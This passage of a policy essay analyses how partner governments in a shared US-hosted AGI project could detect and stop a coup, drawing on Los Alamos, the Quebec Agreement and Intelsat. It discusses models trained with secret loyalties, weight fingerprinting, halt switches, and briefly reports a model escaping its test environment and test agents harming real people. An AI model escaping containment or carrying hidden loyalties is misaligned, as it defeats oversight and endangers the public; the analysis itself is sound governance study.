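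The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, and Fable returned the next day. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* observed that the department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit. If an intelligence explosion brought three years of progress in four months, as Davidson thinks possible, partners shut out for eighteen days, the length of this order, would miss more than five months of progress on average.

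Excluding allies also hurt the host. Defense One (2026) reported that parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 too. A future exclusion might hurt the host much less. SC Magazine UK reports that Fable returned with a system for checking users' nationality, which could let a company block foreigners while Americans kept working.

A policy paper from the University of Surrey advises governments to negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. A treaty for a shared project could give partners' staff a standing exemption from export controls. The host might still exclude them, but doing so would openly break the treaty.

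### The British at Los Alamos

The host would also have good reason to limit access, since any foreign official inside the project could be a spy or saboteur. The best-known precedent for letting allies in is Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

The first members of a British mission of about two dozen scientists arrived at Los Alamos in December 1943. They lived on site and worked beside Americans in most of the laboratory's divisions, but not on plutonium chemistry or metallurgy. The Americans also kept the British out of Hanford, the Washington State plant that produced the plutonium. Within Los Alamos, however, senior scientists could attend weekly meetings on progress across the laboratory.

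These scientists had excellent technical access but very little authority. They were there to help build the bomb, not to supervise the Americans. Belfield writes that Britain and Canada mostly handed over research and some scientists to an American project. Belfield also says the two countries had no part in decisions, despite the joint committee set up by the Quebec Agreement, and no access to the bomb after the war.

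The laboratory's secrecy also made it harder to object. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Because the rules that stop spies can also silence people with legitimate concerns, a partner's staff in an AGI project would need a protected right to report to their own government.

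The case of Klaus Fuchs shows why a host might refuse to grant such a right. Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. He was already spying for the Soviet Union when he became a British citizen in 1942. In 1944 he joined Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, which uses explosives to compress plutonium and set off the bomb. In June 1945, about a month before the first test, he gave his Soviet contact a description of the bomb. The British had vetted him, and the Americans had relied on their assurances. He confessed only in 1950, after codebreakers working on Soviet messages had identified him.

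Belfield calls Fuchs, one of about two dozen British scientists in the Manhattan Project, perhaps its most important spy, but adds that several others were Americans, including the Rosenbergs. Keeping the British out would not have kept the bomb secret. One case is also too few to estimate how likely British scientists were to spy, even though the share of known spies was much higher among them than among the thousands of Americans.

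Partner staff add less to the risk of spying when more people already work inside the project. Suppose each insider independently has a 0.5% chance of being a spy. In a project with 1,000 insiders, the chance of at least one spy is already above 99%, so adding 80 resident staff from partner countries makes almost no difference. If AI has reduced the staff to 50, the chance is about 22%, and the same 80 people raise it to 48%. The host would therefore see partner staff as most dangerous in a highly automated project, which is also where they would be most needed as witnesses.

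### Reading without tampering

A partner's engineer could sabotage a model by giving it a secret loyalty, perhaps to a foreign government, which might be worse than stealing it. Honest testers can also cause accidents. In July 2026 the British institute found that AI agents in one of its own tests had carried out potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations.

Inspectors mostly need read access, which a project can grant without letting them change a model. For work that does change models, Davidson and colleagues recommend that several people review all the code. In a shared project, one reviewer could come from the host government and another from a partner. A saboteur would then have to deceive or recruit a reviewer who works for a different government.

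Davidson and colleagues also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training. A mathematical function turns the weights into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different string. Partners could store the fingerprint of the model they audited and later check it against the fingerprint of the model in use, without holding the weights. This would reveal tampering by either side after the audit, but not a loyalty the model had acquired during training. Partners would also need to trust the equipment that calculates the fingerprint, because otherwise the host could alter the model and report the original fingerprint.

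Auditors may even be able to learn about secret training data without reading it, by questioning an AI system that has access to the data but cannot reveal confidential details. This would reduce the risk of spying if both sides could trust the system's answers.

### Would intelligence alliances solve the problem?

Belfield accepts that spying is a serious concern and ranks an allied project as less secure than a national one, though more secure than a private one. But he argues that the United States already manages such risks. It shares military intelligence and develops technology with its NATO allies, and shares even more sensitive material within the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. American security agencies would vet the staff of an allied AI project.

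American vetting would fix one weakness that Fuchs exposed, the reliance on another country's checks. But it would also let the host choose its own inspectors. Belfield notes that many secure government sites admit only citizens, or even only people born in the country, so the host would have to waive such rules for partners' staff. It could also reject a persistent inspector as a security risk without explaining why. Vetting can also cover a person's finances, drug use and sex life, so the host would hold compromising information about some of its inspectors.

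Intelligence alliances are a limited precedent for this access. Their record is evidence about whether allies can keep American secrets, but partners in an AGI project would also have to look for secrets that an American president or project director was keeping from them. Intelligence allies do not normally have the right to search each other's files for signs of a coup.

Belfield's reply does show that deep cooperation is possible, and no host would consider admitting resident staff without it. The reply's argument is strongest for the four Five Eyes partners, which are only half of the eight partners in MacAskill's proposal, but four founding members are enough to block a major decision. Resident staff from those four countries could be a realistic first step, as long as they were free to share warnings with the other partners. However, these four governments also rely heavily on American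 intelligence, which could make them reluctant to accuse the host.

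## Whether partner governments could act in time

A partner government with proof of a plot still has to consult the other partners, agree on a response and carry it out. Meanwhile, the plotter's AI may be improving. If it improves slowly, a few weeks of consultation may make little difference, but during an intelligence explosion those weeks could determine whether the partners can still stop the coup.

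### How fast a plotter's advantage could grow

Davidson and colleagues base their main warning about speed on Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that fully automated AI research would produce three years' progress in its first four months. That would be nine times the recent pace, and more or better chips would increase it further.

Davidson's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The result depends on how efficient AI software can eventually become, which Davidson estimated partly by asking people to guess. In a comment on the paper, he accepted that his range for this limit was much too narrow and that he should have given very dramatic explosions more probability.

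The main objections concern computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider two possible bottlenecks. Training a model from scratch takes months, and finding better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power, so even a million AI researchers sharing one set of chips would have to wait for results. If a training run takes three months, a project can finish only one run in four months, and most of the three years' progress would have to come from improving existing models. Eth and Davidson think workarounds could keep progress accelerating. For example, researchers might test ideas on small models, though some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones.

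Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that by late 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up were only 1.3 times, or if it were 3 times. A comparison that included every developer's models gave 1.4.

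In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck had yet appeared that would stop further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, a doubled pace is still far from a ninefold one, and a bottleneck might appear only when AI does nearly all the research.

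Another measure is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had calculated a similar rate, about tenfold per year, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

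The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. It is less clear how well the trend applies to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, and OpenAI's were also growing much more slowly than the extrapolation. Models are also weaker at judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

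### What a thirty-day consultation would cost

Suppose the partners take 30 days to agree on a response. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows in one month by a factor of

2^(1 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.21, or 21%.

At Davidson's faster pace, the plotter gains nine months' progress in the same month. The two figures measure different things, but we can roughly convert one into the other. Nine months' progress would make tasks about 2.4 times as long at METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, and 5.7 times as long at the newer rate. During the same consultation, the tasks the plotter's AI can take on could therefore become 21% longer or several times longer, depending on the pace of progress.

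| Time the partners take | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Progress at three years in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6% | 9 days |
| 1 week | 4.5% | 9 weeks |
| 30 days | 21% | 9 months |
| 78 days | 64% | 23 months |

The last row shows how long METR's investigation at Anthropic took. Anthropic was cooperating, and METR's question was much simpler than whether someone was planning a coup. If a partner government wanted an equally careful study before accusing an ally, the findings could be almost two years out of date by the time it received them.

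A 21% gain would rarely be decisive by itself, and partners who were well informed at the start of the month would still have a fair idea of what they faced at the end. Nine months' progress is more serious, because the partners might agree on a response to AI systems that the plotter had already replaced with better ones.

Better AI also does not give a plotter an army straight away. A company head who needs a million drones has to build them, and building factories may take longer than improving software. This gives partners some extra time against a plotter who starts without weapons, but not if the armed forces have already deployed systems that are secretly loyal to the plotter or that the plotter could take over with better hacking tools.

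### How quickly coups succeed or fail

Once a plotter moves openly, the rate of AI progress hardly matters, because a traditional coup is often over in a day or two. According to Singh, a coup is nearly over once most soldiers expect the same side to win. Davidson and colleagues add that troops who might have intervened may not understand what is happening until it is too late.

In South Korea, one of MacAskill's proposed founding members, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got into the building to vote down the decree at about 1 a.m., and Yoon backed down before dawn. The United States, which has tens of thousands of troops in the country, said it had received no advance notice. The legislators who stopped him were already in Seoul and had a legal power they could use at once.

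Foreign governments can sometimes act fast enough to reverse a coup. In February 1964, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, and French troops restored him within about two days. Davidson and colleagues list this coup, which they misdate to 1963, among those that succeeded with very few troops. France had a defence agreement with Gabon and soldiers stationed nearby, and it was far stronger than the plotters. Partner governments would not have that advantage in strength in a confrontation with the United States.

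If a coup still depends on human soldiers, partner governments can help stop it without sending troops. In the first hours, they could announce that they will not recognise the new ruler and have stopped approving the project's use of its chips. That might persuade an undecided officer that the coup will fail, but only if the partners have agreed on the statement beforehand. Such an announcement would not sway an army of robots loyal to the coup's leader, so partners may lose this influence as armed forces automate.

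### How quickly allies decide

Allied governments have made some emergency decisions within days and taken years over others.

| Case | Time taken | What affected the speed |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 | One day to invoke the mutual defence clause provisionally, three weeks to confirm it | Allies waited for evidence that the attack came from abroad. |
| Western freeze of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 | Four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Officials had spent months preparing sanctions. |
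| West African intervention in the Gambia, 2016–17 | Six weeks from President Jammeh's rejection of his election defeat to his departure | Neighbouring states negotiated first and then sent troops. |
| European Union action against democratic backsliding in Hungary | Eight years from Viktor Orbán's return to power to formal proceedings, and about four more to a large freeze of funds | There was no single event to react to, and the strongest penalty needed near-unanimity. |

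How quickly governments can act seems to depend heavily on preparation. They imposed sanctions on Russia within four days of the invasion, but they had been able to see troops gathering at the border for months and had time to prepare. A hidden plot would give partner governments no such warning, so they would need to plan in advance for a coup in general terms.

NATO's decision is probably the closest to what AGI partners would face, because it turned on disputed evidence about who was responsible. But in 2001 the United States was the victim and supplied the evidence. In an AI-enabled coup, the partners might suspect the United States itself, and its government might give them reasons to do nothing. Thirty days therefore looks like a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, guess for a contested accusation. However, these are only four cases, and none involved a shared technical project.

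Partner governments could act faster if they decided in advance what each kind of evidence would justify. For example, they could agree to suspend a model during an investigation if an audit found that it had a secret loyalty. After such a finding, they would only have to debate whether the audit was right.

### Slow seizures

Backsliding usually takes years, so even a government that needs six months to reach a decision could respond many times. But it is hard to decide which step to respond to, because each may be legal and may look too small to justify a crisis with an ally.

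Suppose a leader removes a tenth of the remaining checks on power each year, and partners object only if at least a quarter disappears in one year. They never object, although only 35% of the original checks remain after ten years. If they instead compared each year with the year the project began, they would object in the third year. Real checks on power cannot be measured in percentages, but a fixed starting point would still help partners notice how much had changed.

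Suspending Hungary's voting rights, the EU's strongest penalty, was a drastic step that required nearly unanimous agreement among the other governments, and they never took it. They did withhold money, which they had to approve anyway. A partner in an AGI project might likewise find it easier to delay approving the next model than to accuse the host's president of destroying democracy.

If cheap AI labour shortened backsliding from years to months, partners could lose the extra time and still have no obvious moment to act.

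### Consent before and objection after

Partners can have a say over a new model through an objection rule or a consent rule. An objection rule lets the project use the model unless partners stop it, while a consent rule bars the project from using it until enough partners agree.

Under an objection rule, the project continues while the partner governments deliberate, so they must notice the danger, agree about it and act before the plotter finishes. Under a consent rule, the project has to wait for their decision, and so does a plotter who needs the new model. Partners who take 30 days to decide instead of three are then just as safe, as long as the project obeys the rule.

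Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a seizure of power could take any length of time up to 60 days, with every length equally likely, and that partners always respond if they have time. Under an objection rule, partners who need 30 days to respond would stop half of all attempts, and partners who need ten days would stop 83%.

Now suppose that under a consent rule, 80% of plotters need permission they cannot get, and the other 20% find a way around the rule. The partners have to catch that 20% as they would under the objection rule. Together, the consent rule and the partners stop 90% of all attempts if the partners need 30 days to act, and 97% if they need ten. Acting in ten days instead of 30 raises the share of attempts stopped by seven percentage points under the consent rule, compared with 33 under the objection rule.

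Davidson and colleagues point out that blocking or delaying a political action is often much easier than starting one. They use this to explain how a company head could hold off a government that wanted to break up the company, since a complex antitrust case might take years. An objection rule gives a plotter the same advantage, because the partners have to start something and the plotter only has to delay it. A consent rule gives the advantage to the partners, who can block the plotter by withholding consent.

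Under the consent rule, the delay falls on the project instead. Four 30-day approvals a year would hold it up for a third of the year if work stopped during each wait. At Davidson's faster pace, the project would lose nine months' progress during each wait, so the host would push hardest for exceptions just when the danger was greatest. Partners could shorten the delay by starting their review while the model was still training. They should be more careful about a clause that treats silence as consent after two weeks, since it would turn the consent rule back into an objection rule.

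Consent rules also work only for actions the plotter hasn't taken yet. Partners who approved a model last year cannot withhold consent when its owner starts to misuse it, unless the approval has expired. This is the best argument for short-term permissions, including chip licences.

### A month's pause

MacAskill has proposed a way for governments to gain time before the fastest progress begins, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Once AI crossed an agreed threshold of capability, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to a convention to draft treaties for the intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed the threshold. MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough that other countries' threats could still influence the leader in AI.

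The plan's clear advantage as protection against a coup is that governments would not have to prove anybody was plotting, because what AI could do would trigger the pause. They could use the month to agree on consent rules and emergency powers before they needed them.

A month is a short time for writing treaties, though. The 1945 conference that completed the United Nations Charter took two months, even though it started from a draft the leading powers had prepared. Delegates to MacAskill's convention would also need drafts ready before AI crosses the threshold. Forethought says that the plan may be feasible if countries agree quickly enough, but that enforcement and the technical details might not work. MacAskill accepts that the convention could begin too late if the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks. One remedy is to start the pause automatically when AI crosses the threshold,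 rather than when the delegates arrive.

Pausing development also does not stop anyone from using the models they already have. Davidson and colleagues' low estimate for 2030 was a million AI copies working around the clock. In 30 days they would do 720 million hours of work, which would take one person 400,000 years at the American average of about 1,800 hours a year. A plotter with sole access to those copies could do a great deal of planning during the pause. Partners worried about a seizure of power would therefore have to restrict use as well as training.

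### A halt within 35 seconds

Stopping computers can be much faster than any of this. In November 2026 OpenAI described how it contains its most advanced models. According to its *Control Room*, the system of that name can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers every research job that runs a model, and if it fails, the models stop. Under the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a training job also stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet.

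The switch takes 35 seconds once somebody decides to intervene, but a 30-day consultation before that decision takes about 74,000 times as long. Partners would therefore gain almost nothing from a faster switch, and much more from settling who may use it.

At OpenAI, the company itself decides whether to halt its work, and it has been willing to do so. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. But a company can hardly be relied on to halt a plot by its own chief executive. A shared project would have the same problem if only its director could order a halt, and giving the host government that right would not help against a plot by the host country's president.

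*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that countries first build the ability to restrict dangerous AI and decide later whether to halt it. An AGI project could similarly let a duty officer from each partner order a short halt at any hour, and leave governments to decide later whether to extend it. Suppose the halt lasted 72 hours and only several governments together could extend it. If each of eight partners had a 2% chance per year of ordering a halt by mistake, the project would lose about half a day a year on average. The host might accept that more readily than letting a foreign government stop the project indefinitely. The agreement would also need to limit how often one partner could order a halt, or a single government could keep the project stopped by issuing a new order every three days.

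Seventy-two hours is still too short to settle a contested accusation, if NATO's three weeks are any guide. Partners would probably have to extend the halt before they were sure, so the agreement should require strong suspicion rather than proof for an extension.

Automatic halts could address some dangers without waiting for partner governments to act. The project's computers could stop as soon as an agreed warning sign appeared, such as a missed report or too few human researchers, and stay off until the director had satisfied the partners. But the project's own AI would probably write most of the software that detects these signs. Under OpenAI's design, a plotter could not escape a halt simply by breaking the system that orders it, but the people who run that system could still change whose orders it accepts. Partners would therefore need their own engineers to check every change to the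 system.

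## Whether the host government would keep the agreement

A host government that no longer wants foreign engineers checking its systems can send them home. Votes, inspections and agreed halts mostly depend on the host honouring the agreement, and its reasons to do so may weaken once the project has succeeded.

### Promises from a state that expects to grow stronger

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state wants help from others now and promises them something later in return. If it expects to be much stronger by then, the others know it will be able to ignore the promise, so they have little reason to accept it. The state may be sincere, but it can't prove that its later leaders will keep the promise.

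An example with invented numbers shows how the host's incentive changes after AGI. Suppose the host loses 30 a year, in whatever units it cares about, by obeying the partners' restrictions. If it broke the agreement, it would avoid that loss but lose 10 a year in money, staff and goodwill. Before AGI, the partners can also punish a breach by withholding chips, and the host would lose another 50. Breaking the agreement would leave it 30 worse off, so it complies. After AGI, the host already has the chips it needs, so it would lose only 5 if the partners withheld more. Breaking the agreement would then leave it 15 better off, and everyone can work this out before signing.

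In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked what would stop a centralised project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power", and said they had seen no plan that looked nearly robust enough. A project without rivals can more easily stop sharing its AI, because it shares only as a matter of policy, while a company with rivals has to share with customers to survive.

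It is harder to predict whether a host government would keep an agreement than whether a project would. A government can at least try to discipline a project on its own territory, but no higher authority can make the government obey a treaty. Davidson and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that some safeguards are hard for one party to remove, because removing them would hurt other powerful people, who could resist together. A president who expelled the partners might face opposition from Congress, companies that profit from the project and generals who value the alliance. This is a good reason to expect an ordinary president to comply, but a much weaker one if the president has already neutralised Congress.

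### The Quebec Agreement

Davidson and colleagues suggest the wartime bargain between the United States and Britain over the atomic bomb as a model for sharing decisions. President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August 1943. Its main terms were:

- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else "without each other's consent".
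- Neither would pass on information about it unless both agreed.
- The US President would decide what share Britain received of any commercial benefits after the war.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree the programme of work, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement's meaning.

Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian sat on the committee. It had no voting rule and remained under the governments' control, so it could not overrule either government. Members and their technical advisers could exchange information about the whole project. Other scientists could exchange information only with people working on the same part of it, and they needed the committee's approval to share anything about the design and running of large plants.

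Davidson and colleagues mention only the committee, but the consent clause, which gave Britain a veto over the most dangerous use of the technology, is closer to what partners in an AGI project would want.

The United States asked for Britain's consent to use the atomic bomb against Japan, and *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how little discussion this involved. On 30 April 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the Combined Policy Committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's atomic work, discussed what form the answer should take. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July. Three days later, Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed, and the committee took note (Combined Policy Committee, 1945). Britain did not specify a target or limit the number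 of attacks.

So the host kept its promise, but nobody knows what it would have done if Britain had refused. Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought the British knew they were too weak to do more than approve, and hoped that being helpful would win them atomic cooperation after the war. Other historians argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and was glad to agree.

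Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as a single actor. Churchill's three main advisers on the bomb all had reservations about using it without more diplomatic preparation. One of them, Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to the US Secretary of War on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Churchill refused to fully brief the Cabinet or the Chiefs of Staff. When Anderson asked him to tell more people, he wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill less than two weeks before the first bomb fell, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

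Britain's veto belonged in practice to Churchill alone, and he used secrecy to keep his colleagues from influencing it. This is a serious weakness in the precedent, because an American leader who wanted British consent had only to persuade him. An AGI agreement could avoid this by requiring each partner's consent to come from a cabinet or a parliamentary committee, though that would slow decisions and reveal the project's secrets to more people.

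### How the atomic partnership ended

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a short memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation". Disagreement over what this meant began almost at once, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson.

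Britain had decided to produce its own plutonium and wanted American help with the plants. The American members of the committee pointed out that the new United Nations Charter required members to register their treaties. A revised bargain might therefore become public during UN talks on controlling atomic energy. They also disliked putting plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee argued that Britain had given up atomic projects at home during the war and was entitled to help now. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant anything more.

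The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, then made most of the promised sharing illegal. Roosevelt had never sent the wartime agreement to the Senate, and hardly anyone in Congress knew about it when they voted for the Act. American officials could not find his copy of the 1944 understanding, which someone had filed among naval papers. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) dates the official British publication of the Quebec text to 1954.

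Leading senators learned of the consent clause in 1947 and were appalled that a foreign government could veto American use of the bomb. Britain badly needed American economic aid at the time, so the veto was hard to defend.

But Britain had uranium. Since July 1946 it had split new ore equally with the United States. According to Arneson, Britain was accumulating far more than it could use, while the American programme did not have enough. When the United States reopened negotiations in November 1947, four of its five aims concerned ore. The settlement of 7 January 1948 superseded the whole Quebec Agreement, including the consent clause. The United States got most of the available ore from then on and agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. Britain found the Americans more restrictive about this exchange than it would have liked.

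Belfield says that the United States excluded Britain and Canada from decisions. That is a fair description of the years after the war, but it is too strong for the war years, at least on paper, because Britain had a veto and seats on the committee. Davidson and colleagues are right that the agreement distributed authority, but Britain's share lasted less than four and a half years.

The Atomic Energy Act overrode the promise to share information without Britain's consent, but Britain agreed to give up its veto. It was poor at the time and wanted other things from the United States more. Partners in an AGI project could also agree to give up their veto under such conditions, without the host breaking any promise.

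### Intelsat

The partners did better in Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's plan. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build a communications satellite system alone in the early 1960s. But in 1962 Congress passed a law creating a company, Comsat, to build a global system with other countries. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in August 1964.

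Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally to make room. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, though that minimum fits a starting share of about 61% better.

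Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the votes on top of the American majority, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it if those three supported the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

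In return for these favourable terms, the United States had to agree to renegotiate them later. The interim agreement required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969, according to an American paper from 1967 in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference met two months later. The negotiations took more than two years and made real progress only after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise.

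The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim agreement, and took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat over a transition that lasted until 1979. It also let members set up separate regional systems more easily. The United States had tried to prolong the interim period as long as possible, but it gave up its majority and its control of daily operations broadly as it had expected to.

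### Why a host might keep one bargain and not the other

| | Atomic bomb, 1943–48 | Intelsat, 1964–73 | AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew the terms | A few officials | Governments and the public | Probably the public, though much of the research would be secret |
| Military value | Very high | Limited, since armed forces built their own systems | Probably very high |
| What the host needed from partners | Scientists, then uranium | Ground stations, radio frequencies and customers | Chips, staff and money |
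| Whose bargaining position improved | The host's | The partners' | Probably the host's |

These two cases can't show which of the four differences mattered most, because all of them favoured Intelsat. The last is probably the most important for AGI, since it determines whether there is a commitment problem at all. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans were happy to settle the permanent terms later. The United States mainly wanted control over the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to build, and cared less about later ones. It also could not run a global network unless other countries built ground stations or let Americans build them, so refusing to renegotiate would have endangered cooperation it still needed.

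AGI would probably reverse this. Partners are in their strongest position before AGI exists, and an intelligence explosion could make the host stronger every month. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away its later influence if its dominance is growing.

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought nevertheless copies Intelsat's timing. It sets up an interim arrangement, followed by permanent terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. This avoids locking in decisions that people may later regret. But if AGI arrived in 2030, partners might have to renegotiate as late as 2035, when the host might need them very little. They should at least insist that their existing vetoes remain in force until all founding members agree on a replacement.

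Public terms are the easiest feature of Intelsat to copy. Congress would be unlikely to break an AGI treaty by accident if it had debated and approved it. American companies and politicians would also plan around the treaty and might defend it. But publicity would expose the partners' vetoes to the kind of hostility that senators showed in 1947, and Congress might refuse to approve them.

Approval by Congress also does not stop a president from leaving. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved thirty years earlier, by giving the six months' notice the treaty required. A similar exit clause in an AGI treaty would give the host a lawful way to remove its partners, but partners may also want one for their own protection. A reasonable compromise is to require the host to surrender its copies of the jointly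 built models if it leaves, though this would be hard to enforce.

### What partners could withhold after a breach

The main supplies partners could still withhold are chips or the machines that make them. The host would keep the chips it already has, so an embargo's effect would depend on how long those chips last.

If chip deliveries stopped completely on the day the host broke the agreement, and a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, the host would still have 90% of its chips after one year, 73% after three and 59% after five. If it started with a million AI copies, the low end of Davidson and colleagues' estimate for 2030, it could still run about 590,000 five years later. That assumes no improvement in software, which is unlikely. If better software let each chip run twice as many copies, the host could run more copies five years later than when the embargo began.

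The embargo looks more damaging when compared with the number of chips the host would otherwise have had. If its stock would have doubled every year, two years without deliveries would leave it with about a fifth of the chips it had planned to have. That would matter a great deal to a government racing China, but it might matter very little to a usurper who needed the AI for a few decisive weeks at home.

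Chips are also a worse source of leverage than uranium was. The United States needed more ore to keep enlarging its nuclear arsenal, but an AGI project may be able to keep improving its AI on the chips it already has.

Withholding chipmaking machines would take longer still to have an effect, because factories would keep using the machines they already had, and an advanced chip takes months to make. The Netherlands could hurt production sooner by refusing to supply spare parts and engineers for machines ASML had already sold. The delay would then depend on how many spare parts the factories had, and a host planning to break the agreement could stockpile them first.

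The partners might not control enough of the supply chain anyway. Belfield considers the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC the most important of the allied chip companies, but MacAskill does not include Taiwan among the founding members. The partners could press Taiwan to join an embargo, and the Dutch could threaten to stop supporting its chipmaking machines. Taiwan would then have to choose between the partners and the United States, which it relies on most for its defence. In late 2024 TSMC also began making advanced chips in Arizona, where the host government could order the factory to keep working.

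Forethought notes that the United States would depend less on its allies if it built up its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The shared project could help it reach that point sooner. MacAskill's reasons for the United States to join include a guaranteed supply of chips, first place in the queue for the newest ones, and expanded production at ASML and TSMC. He wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Each delivery of chips would make the project more attractive to the United States but would also make its partners' later threats less effective.

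In 1947 the United States faced a similar problem with British uranium, and it set out to limit Britain's stock to what current projects needed. Partners could ask for the same limit on chips in the host country. They could also own the chips and lease them to the project, or supply them in small batches as the host met its obligations. But an AGI project would need so many chips that even a host without a reserve could have enough to seize power.

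Unlike an embargo, MacAskill's off-switches and split model weights could in principle limit what the host does with the chips and models it already has. They answer Hadshar and Davidson's question most directly, but only if they are in place before the host becomes powerful. Forethought leaves open whether it is technically possible to enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage.

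### Asking for less

MacAskill also tries to reduce the host's reasons for breaking the agreement. His plan, as Forethought summarises it, would give other countries meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project from day to day. He argues that because these demands are modest, allies' threats might not have to be very credible to get the United States to join. The same reasoning applies to keeping the United States in the project, though he makes the argument only about joining.

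In the example at the start of this section, the host lost 30 a year by obeying the partners, and after AGI it would lose 15 through sanctions and reduced cooperation if it broke the agreement. If the partners asked for less, so that the host lost only 12 by obeying, it would do better to comply. The host can therefore have reason to keep an agreement with modest terms even after the partners lose much of their power.

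This works for an ordinary government. For a usurper, breaking the restriction that stands in the way could be worth far more than 12. A rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one person barely constrains a law-abiding president, but it could stop a usurper from taking over the country. If a successful coup is worth 1,000 to the president, neither a penalty of 15 nor the pre-AGI penalty of 60 would deter it. The partners would learn little about what a usurper would do from years of good behaviour under easy terms.

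Modest demands still offer some protection against a coup, because they make the agreement more likely to be in force when someone attempts one. If the host had already left over a quarrel about profits, the partners would have no staff inside the project and no right to see its records.

The drawback is that partners have no say over much of what a plotter would want to control, such as the choice of director and the use of computing power. Letting partners veto those decisions too would give more protection, but it would also give an honest government more reason to resent the agreement.

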